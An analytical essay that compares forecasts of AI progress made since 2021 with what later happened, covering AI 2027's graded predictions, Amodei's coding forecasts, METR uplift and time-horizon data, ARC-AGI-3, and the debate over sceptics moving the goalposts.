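It isn't clear that a trend line would have done better. A forecaster in July 2025 had only one round of scores for the new tier. The first three tiers had a short record, but it was misleading. Within two months of the benchmark's publication, the reported score had jumped from 2% to 24% with o3, a 15-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. One more increase of that size during 2025 would have brought the score to 83%, about twice the actual result.

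### Which rule would have done best

For coding, extending the recent trend in task length would have been the best simple forecasting rule. Over the year to February 2026, it was much more accurate than extending the long-run trend, though still somewhat low. The same enthusiasm for recent progress led forecasters to overestimate scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were already approaching the ceiling. Extrapolation seems to have worked better for task length because it could keep growing.

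No single formula worked well for forecasting progress in mathematics. In 2021, MATH had almost no past results to extrapolate from, and extending o3's jump on FrontierMath would have made a forecast for 2025 far too high. A forecaster would have done better to check how quickly models had solved other new benchmarks, look for improvements already under way, and leave a wide margin for higher scores. This approach combines trend extrapolation with bottleneck reasoning, and Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 are the best documented example of it.

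Extrapolation was clearly the best available way to forecast revenue, but it needed a high growth rate. Even a forecast that revenue would quadruple from its true level at the end of 2024 would have given $25.6 billion, about $5 billion too low. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for December 2026, a 3.6-fold increase, will provide another test, though a single year of revenue can reflect price changes and a few large customers as much as better models.

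These results are stronger evidence for expecting faster progress than for extrapolation as a method. Simply raising every median forecast by a third would have improved accuracy on MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. Most of the errors on AI benchmarks were underestimates, so almost any optimistic approach would have looked good.

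Benchmark forecasts also can't settle the main dispute about automated research, because people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance.

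## Extrapolations that overshot

Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 have mostly been too low, but several prominent forecasts about AI in coding and research were too high. Some extended a measured trend too steeply, while others misjudged what the trend meant for people's work.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

*AI 2027* included enough numbers and dates for its authors to grade it. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they express each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace of change. Overall, 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. An equal-weighted mean of all 15 predictions would be 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the Project averaged by category.

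| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon, during 2025 | Two versions of the curve | 104% of the pace of the model's central curve, 66% of a curve published in error |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

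Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only about a fifth as much as expected, probably because they were already approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

The year 2025 was a weak test of the model's time-horizon forecast, because a curve that grows faster than exponentially can look like an ordinary exponential for a year before the two separate. The model's central curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of perhaps 3 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take 5.3 doublings, or one every two months, while the fastest of METR's fitted trends doubles every 89 days.

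The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift in AI research. Second Thoughts argued in an essay that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point. Suppose forecasters thought uplift was 1.2 in April and expected it to reach 1.4 by the end of the year, but it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.23. That growth is 90% of what they expected. Measured from the forecasters' starting estimate, however, uplift gained only 0.03 of the expected 0.2, a pace of 15%.

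Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall grade to between 70% and 90%, partly because it stopped grading the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute. Uplift still lagged well behind the other measures of progress, and the largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. In the scenario, China's government also consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the Project thinks did not happen.

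The uplift forecast may now be closer to the truth. *AI 2027* forecast an AI research uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures aren't equivalent, because METR attributed only part of the faster progress to help from AI.

The Project converts a pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after the story begins. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32 and end in late 2027. At 75%, they become 28 and end in mid-2027. The Project's February estimate moved from late 2027 to mid-2028 because the Project expects growth in compute and staff to slow.

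This calculation assumes that the rest of the story follows from the first part. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly goes from scoring well on benchmarks to doing most white-collar work. Accurate predictions about the first period are only weak evidence for that leap. Lifland expects useful evidence about the second story to appear before the most powerful systems do, but he thinks it will need careful interpretation.

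### AI writing 90% of the code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

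He didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of all code, and on that reading it was clearly wrong. It was closer to correct for Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts are included, the figure for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

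Anthropic's own statements conflict. In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then limited the claim to many teams. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". But according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code in May. Cherny may have been giving an impression or counting different code. The May figure is more useful because it is at least defined as a share of merged code.

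Anthropic also reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90% in half a year. The share of merged code at Anthropic did rise very fast, but after fourteen months the published figure was still only "more than 80%", so the forecast's timing was wrong by many months.

The share of code written by AI also turned out to be a poor guide to productivity. If writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's week, and AI does 90% of that writing instantly, the engineer still has 73% of the week's work to do and is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises the share without adding much value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would get less than a twofold speed-up even when AI wrote 90% of the code. One reader disagreed and expected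 at least a fourfold speed-up, because engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge.

Anthropic's data suggest that some of the extra code adds little. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, while staff surveyed in April estimated that their output had risen fourfold on average. Even if that estimate is accurate, code grew by about twice the factor that output did.

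In early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei called the measure "a very weak criterion" and said people had mistaken it for a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He said demand for engineers would fall by 90% only after several later stages, including AI doing 90% and then all of today's software engineering tasks from start to finish. Patel had argued that the number of lines written is different from the size of the productivity improvement, since compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, could also be described as writing all the lines of software.

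### Powerful AI by early 2027

Also in March 2025, Anthropic published recommendations to the US government in which it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work by themselves on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic used "expect" in its blog post, but in the document it submitted, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge" that soon. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put the wait at two, three or maybe four years and was 70 to 80% confident.

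Redwood Research proposed a test for the forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, the remote part of scientific research at most individual companies and laboratories, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would be false if AI systems obviously couldn't do these things at the start of July 2027. The author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

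Because that deadline is still ahead, he also worked out what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length. To compare the compressed timeline with real models, he suggested halving METR's 50% time horizons, because work inside a company is harder for AI than METR's tasks.

| Date | What the forecast would require | Closest available evidence |
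|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, halved to 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, halved to between 5.7 and over 135 hours |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; most tasks that take many months | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October |
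| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | In November, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training alone |

Progress was close to this timeline in March and appears to have fallen far behind it by the autumn. The rows don't compare exactly the same kind of work, but the September gap, between several hours and many months, is too large for that to matter much. But the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April was already above the level the timeline required for June. Either uplift can rise a lot while models still fail at long tasks, or the staff overestimated it.

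Anthropic's forecast was much faster than the measured trend, so this case is weaker evidence against trend extrapolation than it appears. Redwood Research argued against the forecast using METR's long-run trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of full automation. That extrapolation was too low, since METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May, but it was much closer than a timeline in which AI would do months of work by September.

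Amodei extended a less precise trend, describing models as moving from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student and then to PhD-level and professional work. This scale has no units, so nobody can count the doublings between PhD-level work and an automated laboratory. Redwood Research gave several reasons why getting from one to the other might take a long time. A company needs AI to beat its best engineers on the hardest problems, rather than typical professionals on typical ones. The last few skills may also be the hardest to train, and even full automation of engineering might come a year or more before powerful AI.

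### The speed-up that developers expected

Uplift was hard to forecast partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

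The trial tested AI in a difficult setting. METR has found that people who maintain a project work many times faster on it than outsiders do, so AI had less time to save. The slowdown may therefore not apply to programmers in general, but the trial does show that better coding scores don't necessarily make expert work faster, and that users may not notice the lack of speedup.

*AI 2027* scored poorly on uplift largely because it came out before the trial. In comments on the grading, an author at the AI Futures Project explained that the team had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because it didn't have METR's result. The estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the team's original estimate for the start of that year.

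METR thought the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in its 2026 follow-up was an underestimate, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Suppose five developers work 1.6 times as fast with AI and five get no benefit, for an average of 1.3. If four of the first five decline to take part, the average among the remaining six is 1.1.

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they rely on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the trial. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of 20 to 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A later survey gave a median speed-up of 2x, and the one in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. A reader of the Project's grading cited individual reports of speed-ups from 30% to 700% with Claude Opus 4.6.

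Developers in the 2025 trial thought that AI had reduced their time to 80% of what it would have been, but their time had actually increased to 119%. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7, and a reported 2 would be about 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same error at an AI company a year later, when the tools were better and people had more practice with them. But this rough correction shows that uplift could have grown a great deal since early 2025 even if the surveys were substantially too high.

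### Passing a test and finishing the job

A benchmark can overstate useful ability even when the model hasn't cheated or memorised anything. In 2026, Parker Whitfill and others at METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. Code can give the right outputs and still be hard to read, break a project's conventions or cause problems elsewhere in the project.

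Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks of a certain length, but maintainers would accept only half of those solutions. Its real success rate is 40%, and the odds of success fall from 4 to 0.67. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, its time horizon would be one-sixth as long. At one doubling every four months, the model would be about ten months behind the level its test scores imply. This estimate is probably too harsh, because a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and another try, and an agent might fix many of the faults given the same chance.

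Ramez Naam makes a similar argument about research, reading OpenAI's chart of success rates on its researchers' real tasks as roughly flat from January to July 2026, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. OpenAI describes success rates over the same months as generally rising at several levels of difficulty. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give small changes in noisy data. Researchers also probably gave agents harder work as the models improved. Sorting tasks by how long a person would need corrects for some of this, but a four-hour task in July may still have been vaguer or more unusual than one in January.

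The level of success is easier to interpret than the trend. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, a 35% success rate on tasks of about 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range, implies a 50% horizon of

$$h = 5.7 \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours}.$$

That is about a quarter of the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The models came from different companies and success was judged by different methods, so the ratio is only approximate. The discount is also larger than the factor of two Redwood Research used.

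### Larger training runs

Scaling laws led many people to expect that each generation of models would need a much larger training run, and *AI 2027* also assumed that training runs would keep growing. But in early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released six months later, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The Project also thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all started from the same base model. Companies publish little about training compute, and the Project stresses that its estimates are extremely uncertain.

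GPT-5 still landed almost exactly on the Epoch Capabilities Index's trend line for reasoning models. Developers had put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Amodei told Patel that performance on many kinds of tasks rose with the logarithm of the time spent on this training, as several companies had reported for mathematics contests. He said larger training runs on ordinary text were also still producing gains.

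If the Project's guess is right, the forecast of an input was wrong, but the forecast of ability based on it turned out well because developers could switch to whichever method gave the best return. Developers may also have postponed larger runs rather than abandoned them. Halstead mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning that companies had fallen behind on ordinary training and could make unusually fast progress by catching up. The jump in Anthropic's internal index with Mythos Preview, which Wiblin attributed to the model's size, would fit this.

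### A fixed gap or a growing one

In these cases, the more serious errors mostly came from treating a metric as a guide to real work. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest exception, because the score itself rose more slowly than forecast. The share of code that AI wrote also grew more slowly than Amodei expected, but it would have been a poor measure of productivity even if he had been right. Time horizons kept growing at least as fast as their long-run trend, but success on OpenAI's research tasks remained well below what those horizons suggested.

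How much this matters for a forecast of automated research depends on whether the gap between tests and work is stable. If horizons on real work are always a quarter as long as those on METR's tasks, a forecaster only has to add two doublings, or eight months at four months each. If the gap is growing, the correction gets larger every year. When measured horizons double every $d$ months and the gap doubles every $g$ months, horizons on real work double every

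$$\frac{d \cdot g}{g - d} \text{ months}.$$

With $d$ at 4 and $g$ at 12, the real-work horizon doubles every six months. Starting from 3.1 hours in October 2026, it would reach one month around September 2028 if the gap stayed fixed, and about a year later if the gap doubled every 12 months.

Naam thinks the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of tidy and messy tasks suggests that it is constant, though only for work that is scored automatically. The gap could shrink at AI companies, which Redwood Research notes can train models on their own code and concentrate reinforcement learning on the work their researchers do. Revenue, which depends on customers finding the models useful, has also grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

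To find out which is happening, a company could give each new model the same set of real research tasks and have the people who assigned the tasks judge the results. OpenAI's data come close to this, but the tasks change as its researchers learn what the agents can do.

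## Claims of missing abilities that failed, and the charge of moving the goalposts

Bottleneck arguments rarely come with dates, but some sceptics have made specific claims that have since been tested on later models. They have said that language models would never do a particular thing, or published questions that a particular model got wrong. Many of these claims failed within a few years. The broader claims behind them have mostly survived, partly because there is no agreement on what would refute them.

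### Things language models would never learn

Yann LeCun claimed in a 2022 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*) that a model trained on text, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explained this.

Chatbots now answer this question easily, but that is weak evidence, because many current models also train on images and because transcripts of the interview explain the example in text. However, a text-only version of GPT-3 could already answer a similar question in 2022. Asked where a person's keys are after the person leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. People rarely write down such facts, but much ordinary writing depends on them, and a model can apparently infer some of them from that writing.

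In May 2024, according to Slashdot, LeCun told the Financial Times that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", have no persistent memory and cannot plan hierarchically. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the claim about reasoning very hard to defend. The claim about memory mostly holds, because the models still largely lack continual learning.

LeCun has since made an exception for mathematics and code. In a conversation that Gamble recounts in *AI for the Real World*, he said that language models work well there because reasoning in those fields is mostly symbol manipulation. For everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there". Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still considers language models essentially a dead end, and wants systems that learn from video, sound and other noisy data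 to predict the results of their actions. He may be right about household robots, but code and mathematics make up much of AI research, so his exception covers a large part of an automated AI researcher's work.

### Marcus's lists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has collected language models' mistakes since 2019. In January 2020, he published a list of simple sentences that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one completion, adding a trophy to a table with two trophies on it made a total of five. In another, a person from Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded from these failures that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Later that year, he co-wrote a similar article about GPT-3, which included a completion in which a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

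*My Bet*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the results of trying the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The model got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marks them, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. To check whether OpenAI had added the answers to Marcus's prompts by hand, the author also tried similar questions, and found no sign that it had.

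These scores somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because Marcus chose the prompts because the older models failed them. Suppose two equally good models each get 70% of a set of prompts right, but their mistakes are unrelated. The second model will then get 70% of the prompts that the first one failed right. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but a fair comparison would also include prompts that GPT-2 had passed.

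Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, according to a follow-up post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. *My Bet* grants that this could be true. ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, restarted the conversation if a user said hello partway through. A programmer could fix that fault without making ELIZA intelligent.

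In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus stands by his 2019 claim that language models lack robust models of how events unfold over time. LeCun disagreed at the time, saying the errors were only about mathematics. The two now hold similar views.

Marcus has also been right about an extrapolation. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI hardware was growing tenfold at least every nine months, and guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. He and Wadhwa had made Musk a similar offer in 2022, for $500,000, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. At the end of 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about six hours and still failed at many tasks that a competent professional could do. Musk had cited the growth rate of hardware without evidence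 that this much hardware would produce that level of ability.

### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

A more technical dispute concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reports that reasoning models begin to fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at seven or eight disks when they have to write out every move. Sceptics saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning, while critics of the paper suspected that the models had run out of room for their answers.

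The evidence is mostly against the critics on this point. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later test that allowed 30,000 tokens and cut no answer short. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models tend to give shorter, incomplete answers to the larger puzzles, which would be unexpected if they kept writing until they ran out of space.

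*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the better objection that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, but the solution takes many moves, and small error rates compound when only a perfect answer counts. The table shows this for a model that gets each move right 97.5% of the time, or makes one mistake every 40 moves on average.

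| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 84% |
| 5 | 31 | 46% |
| 6 | 63 | 20% |
| 7 | 127 | 4% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.2% |

The score collapses between five and eight disks even though the model is equally reliable at every move. To have a 50% chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks, it could make only about one mistake per 1,500 moves on average.

The comment also reports that four models did very well when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The testing was preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have memorised, so this is weak evidence that they can reason about new problems. But it suggests that the weakness matters little for AI research, because a researcher who needed that many exact steps would also write a program.

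### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the most explicit attempt to turn a missing ability into a test. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first, and the ARC Prize foundation now runs the series. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each benchmark to measure how far AI still falls short of it.

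The first two versions are puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples, works out the rule that turns one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. The second version uses harder rules, often several at once. Leading models now score close to the maximum on both.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so an ordinary person doesn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

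OpenAI's models improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's much more widely reported score of 99.9% was achieved with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

With the standard harness, a model can save notes between actions but loses its private reasoning after each one. OpenAI examined Sol's games and found that the model had to work out each game anew at every turn and lost access to its oldest moves. Like OpenAI's own products, the other harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. With similar settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

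TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The 99.9% score is a real result, because OpenAI's customers can use the features behind it. But ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should also succeed with the standard harness. Astra played almost perfectly when the software preserved what it had learned, but much less well when it had to decide for itself what to write down. This fits the evidence from research tasks, where agents often made poor use of notes.

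ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. But with the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported this openly in a post that Chollet reviewed. It called Astra's result a "step-function change" but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

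Astra's notes are also relevant to LeCun's argument. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand of its own and used them to plan ahead, which is roughly what LeCun means by a world model. However, the games were tidy and presented as text, and LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world.

A low first score on a new ARC-AGI benchmark doesn't show that the missing ability is far off. ARC Prize builds each version around things that current models can't do, so the first models tested nearly always score low.

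### The AI effect

Critics complain that sceptics treat an ability as essential to intelligence only until a machine has it. People in the field call this the "AI effect", and the complaint is much older than language models. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought it required real intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it began to look like a matter of fast calculation.

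*My Bet* describes the language-model version as a cycle. A company releases an impressive model. A critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says those tasks require true intelligence. A larger model of the same kind then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

Changing one's mind about what a test measures can be reasonable, though. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that progress in chess and Go had shown how bad people are at these games. The best Go players had thought they were two or three stones short of perfect play, but they turned out to be nine or ten short. People had overrated the game as a measure of intelligence partly because they had no better player for comparison.

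Sceptics respond that a test is only a proxy for an ability. An optician who discovers that a patient has memorised the eye chart is right to use another one, and she isn't moving the goalposts, because she always wanted to know whether the patient could see. The forum post *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems* takes this position, accepting benchmarks as measures of performance but denying that a higher score means a system is closer to general intelligence. For example, image models correctly classify objects such as folding chairs 99.6% of the time in a typical pose, but this doesn't establish that they would recognise the same objects from an odd angle.

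If an AI system keeps passing new tests of an ability, including tests too recent to have been in its training data, critics who said it lacked that ability have to admit at some point that it has it.

### Telling revision from evasion

A critic's case is much stronger if she chose the test before seeing the result. She should also say what both a pass and a failure would mean. In his early lists, Marcus treated GPT-2's mistakes as evidence against the whole approach but didn't say what he would conclude if a larger model got the answers right.

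The critic should also become less confident when a model passes. Bayes' rule shows roughly by how much:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of a pass if the critic is right}}{\text{chance of a pass if the critic is wrong}}.$$

Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that language models lack some ability in principle and that they haven't developed it yet. She gives the next model a 10% chance of passing her test in the first case and 60% in the second. If the model passes, the probability that models lack the ability in principle falls from 50% to 14%. If it fails, the probability rises to 69%. If she later dismisses a pass because the test was poor, she must also dismiss the earlier failures on it.

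Finally, a revised claim should predict something that the other side doesn't expect. LeCun's exception for code and mathematics is a real concession, but "never" has no deadline, and "everyday things" could mean almost anything that models still do badly. Astra's results count heavily against his claim about planning if it covers unfamiliar games, but if it covers only physical tasks, it no longer has much bearing on AI research. ARC Prize does better by these standards because it published the test and its limits in advance and admitted that its expectation about efficiency was wrong, though it has yet to say which abilities the next benchmark will show to be missing.

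### Marcus and Brundage's bet

Marcus has since made a claim that can clearly be proved wrong. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage:

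- following the plot and humour of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require an expert: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

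If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of his. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, although Metaculus forecasters were 99% sure that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030. Eight out of ten tasks is a high bar because even if AI does everything else on the list, it must still produce at least one work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality.

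Some tasks look much closer than they did in 2024. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video game task is within reach, though "almost any" game is a broad requirement. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that build on existing computer-checked libraries, but it is still harder than it sounds because the AI has to translate 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would do that only 36% of the time.

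The weakest part of the bet is the judges' broad discretion. They may have to decide whether something like the Navier–Stokes proof is "paradigm-shifting", when mathematicians say they have learned little from it so far. Otherwise, the bet meets the standards above quite well. It has a deadline, a cost limit and public amendments. Both men also agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so Marcus would find it hard to argue afterwards that the tasks were trivial.

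The result of the bet may not settle much about automated AI research. An AI system could run a laboratory without being able to write a good screenplay, so Brundage might lose the bet even though the event most forecasters care about had already happened.

### When extrapolators move the goalposts

People who extend trends can avoid admitting mistakes too, usually by changing the milestone. Dario Amodei hadn't said whose code his 90% forecast covered, so he could narrow it to teams at Anthropic after the deadline had passed. Kokotajlo's decision to lower the time horizon needed for an automated coder is easier to defend, because he announced it along with a new date that can turn out to be wrong. However, he hadn't said beforehand what would change his mind.

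Forecasters can also change the fitting window, the period of past data they extend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, extending METR's trend since 2019 gives about 44 hours a year later, while extending its trend since 2024 gives about 206 hours. Switching to the shorter window therefore makes a different and riskier prediction, which is fair as long as the forecaster sticks to it. A forecaster who returns to the longer window when growth slows, without counting the miss, is moving the goalposts just as they accuse the sceptics of doing.

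One safeguard is to publish the forecasts from both windows and a rule for choosing between them, such as switching only after three models in a row exceed the older trend's 90% range. Sceptics could similarly name the next few tests they expect models to fail, with probabilities and dates.
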